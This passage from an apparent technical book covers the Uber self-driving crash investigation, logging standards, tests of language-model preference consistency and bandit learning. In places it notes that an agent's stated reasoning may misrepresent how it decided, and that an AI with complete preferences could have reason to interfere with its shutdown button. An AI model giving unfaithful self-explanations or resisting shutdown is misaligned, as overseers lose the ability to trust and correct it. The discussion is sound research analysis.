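| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Car plans to steer around the object |
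| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering around it is no longer possible; one-second delay begins |
| 1.0 | | | Driver looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Delay ends; alert sounds; car plans to slow down gently |
| 0.02 | | | Driver turns the wheel at 39 mph (63 km/h), which switches the system off |

The driver braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The woman was walking across the road towards the car's lane the whole time. For the first four seconds, the software predicted either that she would stay in another lane or that she would travel along it beside the car. Neither prediction gave the car a reason to brake. Choosing to carry on was therefore rational in Rakow's sense, because it fitted the system's false beliefs about her.

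The NTSB gives two accounts of why the car never labelled her as a pedestrian. In one passage, it attributes this to the lack of a crosswalk and a design that did not consider jaywalking. Elsewhere, it describes a system that could recognise pedestrians anywhere but did not assign them the goal of crossing the road when they were away from a crosswalk. The second account fits the description of the prediction rules better. It also means the car had two separate problems, since a correct label would have helped only if the software had kept it long enough to measure her movement.

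### The one-second delay

The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s² per second. It then suppressed braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The safety driver could take over during that second, but the car gave no alert at this point. Uber said it added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently.

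If the hazard was still there after one second, the car braked only if it could prevent the collision within those two limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow gently. It would not brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact.

The logged speeds show that the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began. It was travelling at 43 mph, or 19.3 metres per second. The steady deceleration needed to stop in that distance is the speed squared divided by twice the distance:

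19.3² / (2 × 22) ≈ 8.5 m/s²

This was more than the software allowed, but slightly less than the approximately 9 m/s² that police found the car could achieve on that road.

Removing the delay would not have been enough to prevent the collision. If braking can increase by only 5 m/s² each second, it takes 1.4 seconds to reach the limit of 7 m/s², and the car had 1.2 seconds left. By a rough calculation, a car that started braking immediately within these limits would still have reached the point of collision at 30 to 35 mph. After the crash, Uber removed the delay, allowed the car to brake even when braking could only soften an impact, and raised the limit on how quickly braking can increase from 5 to 20 m/s² each second. With the higher limit, the same calculation gives a speed of a little over 20 mph at that point.

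Anyone who knew these rules could have worked out beforehand that the car would barely slow down if it recognised a hazard this late. As at Warsaw, this predictable behaviour resulted from a design choice that had a sensible purpose.

The Volvo also had its own system to warn the driver and brake for pedestrians, but this was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. According to Uber and Volvo, the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path. In 17 of them, its system slowed the car enough for her to get clear, and in the other three it cut the impact speed to below 10 mph. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the situation on a closed track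 with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

### What the safety driver was doing

A camera inside the car showed the driver looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Records from a video service showed that her account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and react in time to prevent the crash.

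The agency named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and lack of measures against automation complacency, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that rarely fails. Uber had inward-facing cameras but seldom reviewed the videos, and about five months before the crash it stopped putting a second person in each car. The agency's other contributing factors were Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

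### Three levels of traceability

The Tempe investigation shows that "traceable" can mean at least three different things:

- An **event record** shows what happened and when.
- A **replayable record** also preserves the inputs and the software version, so that someone can run the decision again.
- A **causal account** identifies what produced the decision and what would have changed it.

Uber's log was a very good event record. It showed every change of label and every predicted path. But an engineer could not tell from the log alone whether the software discarded the tracking history because of a rule or a fault. Investigators also needed to know how Uber had designed the system.

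| Finding | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The label kept changing, and the predictions were wrong | Driving log |
| A change of label erased the tracking history | Log for the effect, design information for the rule |
| The car waited one second before acting | Log for the delay, design information for the rule, Uber's statements for the purpose |
| Volvo's braking system was off | Design information and statements from both companies |
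| The driver was looking down at her phone | Inward-facing camera and streaming records |
| Uber rarely checked its drivers | Company records and interviews |
| Why the software labelled the woman "other" or "vehicle" | Not established |

NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the technical report behind the final one, explains the prediction and braking rules but doesn't describe a review of the source code. The code could have confirmed that the program followed those rules. It would probably have been less useful for explaining the labels if they came from learned components, as is usual in self-driving cars. The report's explanation goes back only as far as the labels, just as the rescue robot's would go back only as far as the belief "human" if a neural network supplied it.

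Interviews revealed information that the car's logs could not contain. Safety drivers said they routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber trained them for this but had not designed the software to account for it. The logs also corrected the driver's account. She said that just before the crash she had been using the car's tablet, which showed the route and let her report unusual events, but its records showed that she had not touched it for 19 minutes.

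The record could also be replayed. Uber gave investigators a playback of the sensor data at their request, and ran the data from the crash through a newer version of its software, from September 2018. According to the NTSB, Uber reported that this version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross the car's path, and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before impact.

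This is strong evidence that better software could have prevented the crash, but it doesn't show which change would have been responsible. The new version kept an object's tracking history when its label changed, but it also differed in many other ways. To test whether the discarded history was decisive, an engineer would have to change only that rule in the original software and run the data again. Replays also become less reliable once the new software acts differently. As soon as the car brakes, its sensor readings would differ from the recorded ones, so engineers need a simulation to find out what happens next.

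### IEEE 7001 and its levels

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that publishes technical standards, has tried to make transparency something an assessor can check. Its standard IEEE 7001-2021 applies to all autonomous systems, from robot toys to software that recommends loans. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft that led to the standard. The colleagues include Dennis, Theodorou and Wortham, whose work on verification and robot transparency appeared earlier.

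The draft defines transparency as honest information about the causes of a system's behaviour, in a form the recipient can understand. Because different people need different information, it grades a system separately for five groups of stakeholders, from level 0 (no transparency) to level 5 (the maximum achievable).

| Group | Examples of what the levels require |
|---|---|
| Users | A manual (1), an interactive guide (2), answers to "why did you just do that?" (3) and "what would you do if…?" (4) |
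| General public and bystanders | The system identifies itself as a machine (1) and shows what data it collects (2) |
| Safety certifiers | Descriptions of the system and how its developers validated it (2), a simulation of it (3) |
| Accident investigators | Recordings and logs of increasing detail (1 to 5) |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | Certified quality management (1), an ethical risk assessment (2), full audit trails (4) |

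A system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a robot could comply just by having a suitable manual. Winfield and colleagues therefore think it is misleading to say only that a system is compliant, and want the assessment to list the system's level for each group. The standard doesn't set the level a product needs. Designers are supposed to decide this by assessing the harm a failure could cause. In one example, about a hospital vacuum cleaner, a fictional company chooses level 3 for accident investigators because the machine has few behaviours and doesn't learn. By that reasoning, designers of a self-driving car should aim for level 4 or 5.

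To reach an investigator level, a system must also meet all the lower ones. The table applies the draft's definitions for robots to Uber's car.

| Level | Requirement | Uber's car |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A device that records the surroundings and can play them back | Met by the cameras and the playback |
| 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs | Largely met, but the data left it unclear whether the final slowdown began before the driver took over |
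| 3 | A log in an open or industry-standard format that also includes high-level decisions | Decisions logged, but in a proprietary system with no sign of a standard format |
| 4 | The reasons for high-level decisions | Partly met: the predicted path explains the car's plan, but nothing explains the label |
| 5 | Tools that help investigators visualise the log | Partly met by Uber's playback |

The car therefore reaches only level 2, although its log was detailed enough to explain most of what it did. Requiring a standard format makes investigators less dependent on the manufacturer to decode the evidence. In 2021, Winfield and colleagues knew of no such standard for robots in general. Cars had a closed standard for event data recorders, the road equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, and another was in development.

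Level 4 comes closest to requiring a causal account, but under it the machine records its own reasons. The people drafting the standard debated whether this was desirable, because a system's explanation of itself is an interpretation and may introduce errors that a plain log would not. For example, a language-model agent that writes out its reasoning might appear to reach level 4 even if the text does not reflect how it actually decided. An investigator would be safer with both the stated reasons and a replayable record to test them against.

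### The logging duty in the EU AI Act

IEEE 7001 is voluntary, but Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires systems that the Act classifies as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify when a system may present a risk or may have been substantially modified. They must also help the provider monitor the system after selling it, and help the organisation using it monitor how it operates.

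The article lists what to store only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must contain at least the start and end of each use, the database the system searched, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. Other articles require providers and users to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period.

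The duty doesn't apply yet. Lawmakers postponed it with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). *Article 113*, the part of the AI Act that sets its dates, now gives two for the high-risk requirements:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, credit scoring and biometric identification.
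- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, listed in Annex I.

One reason for the delay was that developers lacked technical standards to follow. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* notes that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By late October 2026, they had published the quality management standard for high-risk systems and were still working on the others.

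Even in 2028, Article 12 will not apply directly to self-driving cars. The AI Act lists road vehicles in Section B of Annex I, along with aircraft, and leaves them mainly to their own safety laws. It only requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain new rules under those laws. The 2026 amendment (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*) moved machinery to the same section. For machinery, the Commission must add the high-risk requirements to the existing rules, so a logging duty should eventually reach industrial robots.

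Article 12 requires an event record, but not enough data to replay a decision or explain what caused it. Under Article 86, if an organisation uses the output of most kinds of Annex III system to make a decision that significantly affects someone, that person can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A rejected loan applicant could use this right, but the family of a pedestrian killed by a self-driving car could not. The organisation gives the explanation, which need not trace the model's internal steps.

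### The UN rules for vehicles

Many countries base their vehicle standards on UN regulations, although the United States does not apply them. UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that can keep their lane without the driver's help on motorways and similar roads. These cars must have a data storage system for automated driving, which records events such as the automation switching on or off, a request for the driver to take over, the start of an emergency manoeuvre, a detected collision and a severe failure. Each entry has a date and a time to the nearest second, and investigators must be able to identify the software version that was running.

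For some events the system must also store a reason from a fixed list, such as "the driver braked" or "system failure". The regulation doesn't require a record of the objects the car detected, the labels it gave them or the paths it predicted. It would not have applied to the road in Tempe, but a similar record of that crash might have shown only that the driver took over and that a collision followed within the same second, because Uber's car never began an emergency manoeuvre. UN regulators have since drafted a broader regulation for automated driving systems, which is meant to cover other roads and cars without a driver.

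UN Regulation No. 160 covers ordinary event data recorders, which store measurements such as speed, braking and accelerator position for the last five seconds before a crash. These measurements show how the car moved, but not why its software made a decision. The recorders also save data only when triggered, typically by an airbag deploying or the speed changing by more than 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds. A recorder that relied on these triggers might have saved nothing in the Tempe crash, where the airbags did not deploy and the car slowed by only about 3 km/h between the driver turning the wheel just before the impact and braking after it.

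## Language models tested for consistent choices

Whether a decision is rational depends on the goals behind it, so even a complete record of the decision isn't enough to judge it. The designers of ACAS X assigned a numerical penalty to every outcome, and anyone can check its choices against those penalties. Nobody writes such a list for a language model, a neural network that learns to continue text from a huge collection of human writing. Researchers instead test whether the model's choices are consistent, meaning that a single set of goals could explain them all. When they write that a model "prefers" something, they usually mean only that it tends to pick it.

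### The axioms of expected utility

The best-known definition of consistent choice comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who published their theorem in the 1940s. It concerns choices between lotteries, which give each possible outcome some probability. Their four axioms are:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
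- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, there is a probability *p* at which it is indifferent between B and a lottery that gives A with probability *p* and C otherwise.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers some chance of A to the same chance of B when both lotteries otherwise give the same third outcome.

An agent satisfies all four exactly when we can give each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher probability-weighted average utility.

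Suppose an agent's best outcome is a week in Rome, with utility 1, and its worst is a week at home, with utility 0. By the continuity axiom, the agent values a guaranteed week in Leeds the same as some chance of Rome, with home otherwise. If that chance is 0.7, the utility of Leeds is 0.7. By the independence axiom, we can replace Leeds with this 0.7 chance of Rome in any lottery. A coin toss between Leeds and home then becomes a 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 chance of Rome, which equals its expected utility, 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.35. Every lottery reduces in this way to a chance of Rome equal to its expected utility, and the agent prefers the larger chance.

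*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) turns these axioms into tests for language models. For completeness, a model has to pick the same option whichever comes first. For continuity, it should switch from a lottery to a sure outcome at a single threshold. For independence, its preference between two lotteries should stay the same when each is mixed with the same third lottery.

### Money pumps

The usual argument for transitive preferences is that a trader can exploit an agent that lacks them. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 for any swap it prefers. It starts with C. A trader sells it B for C and $1, then A for B and $1, then C for A and $1. The agent has C again but is $3 poorer, and the trader can start over. Buchanan and Foster (2026) warn in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that a counterparty could do this to a language model that trades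 on someone's behalf.

An agent with cyclic preferences can avoid losing money if it foresees all three trades and refuses the first. But a language model that handles each offer in a fresh session has no record of the earlier ones.

### Finding contradictions in purchases

Economists can also test consistency by looking at what an agent buys, without asking about its preferences. If it buys bundle *x* when it could have afforded bundle *y*, its choice reveals that it likes *x* at least as much as *y*. If *y* was cheaper, the revealed preference is strict, because the agent could have bought *y* and had money left for more. Under the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP), if a chain of revealed preferences leads from *x* to *y*, no purchase may reveal a strict preference for *y* over *x*. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly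 when some well-behaved utility function, in which more is always better, explains all of them.

Suppose an agent buys apples and bread. When an apple costs 1 and a loaf costs 2, it buys 2 apples and 4 loaves. When an apple costs 2 and a loaf costs 1, it buys 4 apples and 2 loaves.

| Prices (apples, bread) | Cost of (2, 4) | Cost of (4, 2) | Agent buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 10 | 8 | (2, 4) |
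| (2, 1) | 8 | 10 | (4, 2) |

Each time, the agent spent 10 when the other bundle cost 8. The first purchase reveals a strict preference for (2, 4) over (4, 2), and the second reveals the reverse, so no such utility function can explain both.

Afriat's critical cost efficiency index measures how serious such conflicts are by shrinking every budget by the same factor *e* until the conflicts disappear. In the example, the rejected bundle costs 8 and the budget is 10, so the conflict lasts until *e* falls to 0.8. The index is 0.8, which economists interpret as wasting up to a fifth of the budget.

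An index of 1 usually means that the choices obey GARP, but *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out an exception when a rejected bundle costs exactly as much as the chosen one. For example, suppose an agent buys (4, 6) at prices (1, 1), when (6, 4) also costs 10. It then buys (6, 4) for 16 at prices (2, 1), when (4, 6) costs 14. These choices violate GARP, but the index is still 1 because shrinking the budgets by any amount, however small, removes the conflict.

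### GPT's budget choices

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) were the first to apply this test to a GPT model, in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, divide 100 points between two goods at each of 25 random pairs of prices. The goods were two risky assets, money now and money in a month, money for the model and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. They ran each set of 25 choices 100 times, and also tested 347 people.

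| Average index | Risk | Time | Sharing | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, standard wording | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.967 | 0.963 |
| GPT, standard wording | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| GPT, prices reworded | 0.901 | 0.884 | 0.698 | 0.894 |
| GPT, choice of 11 bundles | 0.843 | 0.908 | 0.871 | 0.780 |

The test was hard to pass by luck, since 99.9 per cent of simulated agents that chose at random violated GARP. But GPT's scores dropped sharply when the researchers wrote prices as "Y points = 1 unit" instead of "1 point = X units", even though the budgets stayed the same. Giving the model a list of 11 bundles to choose from had a similar effect. People's choices also became less consistent, but the drop was smaller. Chen and colleagues suggest that in unfamiliar formats the model may fall back on phrases that are common in its training text, such as "50-50 split".

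Later work hasn't produced a stable consistency score for language models in general. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that test results depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject of the choice.

### Fitting utilities to a model's answers

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested a much wider range of preferences. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 language models which of two events they would prefer. For most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they put the options in both orders.

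They then fitted a model in which each outcome's utility varies randomly around an average μ with a spread σ. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative curve of the normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both spreads are 1, the model should choose *x* about 76 per cent of the time. If one set of averages and spreads also predicts answers that the researchers left out of the fit, the preferences are close to a single ranking.

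The fit improved as models became larger. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of randomly sampled triples formed a cycle, and the utility of a lottery was close to the expected utility of its outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems had emerged in the models. Some of the values were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it might deny this if asked directly.

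*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) found the same basic result in seven newer models. Utilities fitted to their choices predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fit.

### Changes in wording

The exchange rates between lives were less robust. A critic reran part of the experiment with the published code and pointed out that the question never said what happened to the people in the option the model rejected. When the wording made clear that they would die, GPT-4o's rate fell from 6.2 American lives per Japanese life to 1.7.

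The paper's first author replied that the questions deliberately asked which news was better, so the new wording described different states of the world. The author also reported that rates moved much closer to one-to-one when models could reason before answering, and agreed that the models had no single utility function. The critic answered that news about a life is a poor measure of the life's value. For example, someone who hears that an American has recovered from malaria also learns that an American caught malaria, which is unusual and might mean an outbreak. I think this is a serious problem for the claim about lives, though it doesn't affect the finding that the models' answers are consistent with each other.

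Mazeika and colleagues had themselves varied the language, spelling, labels and phrasing of the questions for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and found that the utilities stayed highly correlated. Utilities can stay highly correlated even when exchange rates change a lot, because a small shift in utility can produce a large change in the rate. They modelled the utility of saving *N* people as *a* ln *N* + *b*, so if *a* is the same for two groups, the exchange rate between them is *e*^(Δ*b*/*a*), where Δ*b* is the difference in *b*. With *a* = 0.4, a shift of only 0.5 in Δ*b* changes the rate by a factor of 3.5.

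Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found a similar weakness in models' judgments about prices. They described a person's tastes to six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They asked the models for the most the person would pay for an option, and for how much one option's price could change before two offers were equally good. If a model estimates that the person would pay at most $400 for flight X and $460 for flight Y, and the flights cost $300 and $330, then X is $100 below the person's maximum and Y is $130 below. The model should therefore answer that Y's price could rise by $30 before the offers were equally good.

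The two methods disagreed by more than chance in 42 to 88 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model, and clearly favoured opposite offers in 2 to 12.5 per cent. Even the best-fitting set of values differed from the models' answers by 2 to 6 per cent of the typical price for flights and apartments, and by 19 to 45 per cent for hotels. Ford and colleagues didn't test people, who also contradict themselves about prices, so the results don't show whether the models are less consistent than people.

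### Changes in order

Many models also favour an option because of its position. Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between investments with different returns and risks. After correcting for position, they found that every model always preferred a clearly better investment, and transitivity scores ranged from 0.857 to 1. But when both options were identical, most models strongly favoured one position. Adding a third investment that was clearly worse also changed the odds of a model choosing one of the first two over the other. They argue that position bias between identical investments does no harm, and that the changing odds affect choices only when two options are nearly equal.

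In a related defence, Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model which always answers "A" when the options are close is expressing indifference, as a person might on a questionnaire. Averaging the answers over both orders of the options turns this habit into a 50–50 preference, and they show that this averaging makes the fitted utilities much better at predicting other choices.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, show that averaging a model's answers can hide inconsistent choices. They asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, using seven kinds of violation and six levels of severity, and presented each pair in both orders. This gave 60 sets of choices. In 36 of them, a single ranking matched the model's more likely answer for every pair, but the model followed the ranking at least 90 per cent of the time in only 8. Reversing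 the order changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 cases. In one case, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven in one order and the second-least bad in the other.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, and these four rankings were nearly the same. But none of these rankings matched any of the model's individual sets of answers. Some of this variation may be reasonable, because the severity levels used different stories. The effect of order is harder to defend, because even if the model is indifferent between the options, a user who asks once gets a definite answer that depends on which option came first. The researchers read the models' first word without letting them reason, so models that think before answering might do better.

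### One ranking or several?

Some cycles have causes other than position and wording. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven models to compare every pair of 50 items in each of four subjects: city populations, the half-lives of atoms, jokes, and whom a runaway car should hit. With the wording and order fixed, the models' answers were more inconsistent than random noise around one ranking could produce.

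They propose that a model may draw on several consistent rankings. If it uses the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B equally often, A beats B in two of the three, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two. The combined answers form a cycle, although every ranking is transitive. This is the voting paradox the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century.

Mixtures of rankings often predicted new answers better than a single ranking did. But mixtures can't fully explain the inconsistency, because for Gemma 4 31B the best mixture contained only one ranking in three of the four subjects, and its answers were still inconsistent. Training may also contribute. In tests of ten Llama models, *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) found few clear cases of intransitivity, all in versions trained to chat or follow instructions.

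### What does a high score show?

A high consistency score doesn't show that a model's goals are good. An agent that always chose the option that killed the most people would satisfy every axiom. The exchange rates in *Utility Engineering* are troubling because they come from fairly consistent answers.

A high score on Chen and colleagues' test doesn't show that a model weighs its options. A one-line program that always spends half its budget on each good would score a perfect 1, and it would also pass their check that purchases fall as prices rise.

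The preferences a model expresses in a questionnaire may not guide its behaviour elsewhere. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models named their highest-utility option in more than 60 per cent of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. Zhou and Ackerman told models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition. Work done for an outcome the model had ranked highly beat work done for a low-ranked one 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to try hard produced the better work 76.8 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that the preferences don't affect effort, but a model might still act on them when choosing between actions.

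No finite test can establish that a model will always be consistent. In the apples and bread example, the agent passes after its first purchase and fails after its second. If a model passed 10,000 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. That limit applies only to questions of the same kind, and GPT's scores fell when only the wording of the prices changed. The proofs about ACAS Xu covered every input in a region, but nobody has a comparable proof that a large language model's choices are consistent.

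### Do rational agents have to maximise expected utility?

Some writers on AI risk expect advanced systems to become expected-utility maximisers. They argue that any other agent would follow dominated strategies, meaning ones worse than an available alternative, and often cite "coherence theorems" in support. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, argues that no theorem proves this claim. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved what follows if an agent satisfies their axioms, but not that an agent which breaks one will follow a dominated strategy.

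Thornley mainly argues against completeness. Suppose an agent has no preference between a career in law and one in music. If it were indifferent, an extra $1,000 a year would make it prefer law. But it may still have no preference after the raise, because the two careers are too different to compare. Philosophers call this a preferential gap.

A trader could try to exploit the gap by getting the agent to swap law plus the raise for music, and then music for law without the raise, leaving it $1,000 a year worse off. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid this by never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. It would then refuse the second swap without having to decide whether law is better than music.

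*Confusions About Arguments From Expected Utility Maximisation* mentions another example, from the researcher John Wentworth, of an agent made up of several subagents with different goals. If the agent accepts a trade only when no subagent objects, nobody can lead it through a cycle of trades back to where it started, because at least one of those trades would leave a subagent worse off. A model that picked one of its rankings at random for each trade could be led through such a cycle.

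In the discussion under *There are no coherence theorems*, a critic compared the argument to denying that there are impossibility theorems about voting because Arrow's theorem rests on assumptions. The critic said that the coherence theorems are real and do concern coherence. Thornley answered that the name doesn't matter, since the claim about dominated strategies is false whatever we call it. *Let's look for coherence theorems* makes that claim more precise, proves that it is false in general and then looks for versions that might hold. Thornley has the stronger argument, although the theorems still matter to anyone who has independent reasons to accept the axioms.

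Preferential gaps also make the experiments harder to interpret. A model forced to choose between law and music might pick each one half the time, whether it is indifferent between them or has a preferential gap. To tell the difference, researchers would have to improve one option slightly and see whether the odds change. Mazeika and colleagues instead measure completeness by how confidently and consistently a model chooses.

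Thornley thinks gaps in AI systems' preferences could make them safer. A useful agent with complete preferences will often have a preference about whether people press its shutdown button, which gives it a reason to interfere, while an agent with the right gaps might have no such preference. But nobody could deduce from that agent's preferences alone what it will choose within a gap, so its designers would have to specify a further rule for those cases.

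## A learner choosing between two uncertain options

The consistency axioms test whether one set of goals could explain an agent's choices. But a system that learns can have clear goals and still not know which action serves them best. The simplest version of this problem is the two-armed bandit, named after a slang term for a slot machine.

Suppose a warehouse robot can pick up parcels with a suction cup or a claw. Suction works 60 per cent of the time and the claw 50 per cent, and each attempt is independent. The software does not know these rates at the start and finds out only whether each attempt succeeded. It can exploit what it has learned by using the grip that has done better so far, or explore by using the other one to learn more about it.

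Regret measures what this ignorance costs. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, use a version that compares the learner with one that always chooses the better option. Over *n* attempts with two options, it is

R(n) = Δ × E[N(n)]

where Δ is the gap between the two success rates and E[N(n)] is the expected number of times the learner chooses the worse option. Here Δ is 0.1, so a robot that uses the claw 1,000 times has lost 100 successes on average.

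A robot that tries each grip once and then always uses the one with the higher average can get stuck with the worse grip. In 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 per cent of runs, suction fails on its first attempt and the claw succeeds. Suction's average is then 0 and the claw's can never fall to 0, so the robot uses the claw forever. Over 10,000 attempts, these runs alone bring the regret to about 0.2 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 200.

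### Thompson sampling

In 1933 the biostatistician William Thompson proposed a better rule, which he had designed for assigning patients to treatments. It repeats four steps:

1. Count the successes S and failures F of each grip so far.
2. For each grip, draw a random number from the Beta(S + 1, F + 1) distribution. This distribution shows how plausible each success rate is after those results, if all rates were equally plausible at the start.
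3. Use the grip with the higher number.
4. Record the result.

Suppose suction has failed once and the claw has succeeded once, which is where the simpler rule got stuck. The probability density for a success rate *x* is 2(1 − x) for suction and 2x for the claw. The probability that suction gets the higher number is

∫₀¹ 2(1 − x) × x² dx = 1/6

so the robot still uses suction one time in six. If it uses the claw next and fails, the probability of suction rises to 3 in 10. As results accumulate, the distributions become narrower and the robot explores less, but the probability of exploring never reaches zero.

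Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012), in *Thompson Sampling*, were the first to prove that when outcomes are successes or failures, this rule's regret eventually grows as slowly as that of any learner that does well at all success rates.

### Why a good learner has to use the worse option

Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins had established this limit in 1985. Their theorem applies to learners that are uniformly good, meaning that for every pair of different success rates, the expected number of times they choose the worse option grows more slowly than any positive power of *n*. For such a learner, as *n* grows, this number is at least about

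ln n / kl(p, q)

where *p* is the worse option's success rate, *q* is the better one's, and

kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, kl(*p*, *q*), measures how much evidence one attempt gives on average that the rate is *p* and not *q*. For the robot, kl(0.5, 0.6) is about 0.0204 and ln 10,000 is about 9.21, so the formula gives about 450 uses of the claw in 10,000 attempts, or a regret of about 45.

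The proof compares the warehouse with another in which the claw works slightly more than 60 per cent of the time. A uniformly good learner has to do well in both. Wrongly giving up on the claw in the second warehouse would cause extra failures in proportion to *n*, so the probability of doing so has to be roughly 1/*n*. After *s* uses, the probability that this better claw produces results typical of a 50 per cent claw is roughly e^(−0.0204*s*), which falls to 1 in 10,000 when *s* is about 450.

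The theorem holds only for uniformly good learners. A robot programmed always to use suction has no regret in this warehouse, but it isn't uniformly good because it would do terribly wherever the claw is better. The formula describes long-run growth and is not an exact minimum for 10,000 attempts. If the claw worked 59 per cent of the time, the formula would give about 44,000 uses of the claw, more than the total number of attempts. *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) describes how researchers have since extended the bound to other kinds of outcomes and to reinforcement learning, in which actions also change the situation the learner faces next.

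"Always rational" can't mean always choosing the action that is actually best, because to do that in every warehouse, a learner would need to know the success rates before it started.

### When exploring is rational

On the Bayesian account, using the claw can be the right choice even though the claw is worse. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible set of success rates, and updates it after every attempt. It follows the policy with the highest expected total payoff. An attempt can add to this total by lifting a parcel and by providing information that improves later choices. If the information from trying the claw is worth more than the expected immediate loss, trying it is rational at the time, whatever its true success rate.

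A learner that ignores the value of information can stop learning altogether. In *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010) study a seller who knows that one of two demand curves is correct. In one of their examples, the probability of a sale at price *p* is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. Both curves give 0.5 at a price of 1, so the seller can't tell them apart by whether customers buy at that price. If the seller thinks the second curve is correct with probability 2/3, a price of 1 maximises the expected revenue from the next customer. The seller charges 1, learns nothing and so keeps charging 1 forever. The best price is about 0.78 under the first curve and 1.33 under the second, so the seller permanently loses 6 to 8 per cent of the possible revenue. Harrison and colleagues describe two modified policies whose total expected loss stays below a fixed limit,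 however many customers arrive. This doesn't contradict Lai and Robbins, whose learners have to cope with every possible success rate, not just two known curves.

The best policy is hard to calculate directly because it has to cover every possible sequence of results. In the 1970s John Gittins found a way to rate each option separately. The Gittins index of an uncertain option is the guaranteed payment per round that would make the learner indifferent between taking the payment and trying the option, with the right to switch to the payment later. Always choosing the option with the highest index is optimal if the options are independent, an option changes only when the learner uses it, and each round counts a fixed fraction less than the one before. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, a success in the next round is worth 0.9 of a success now.

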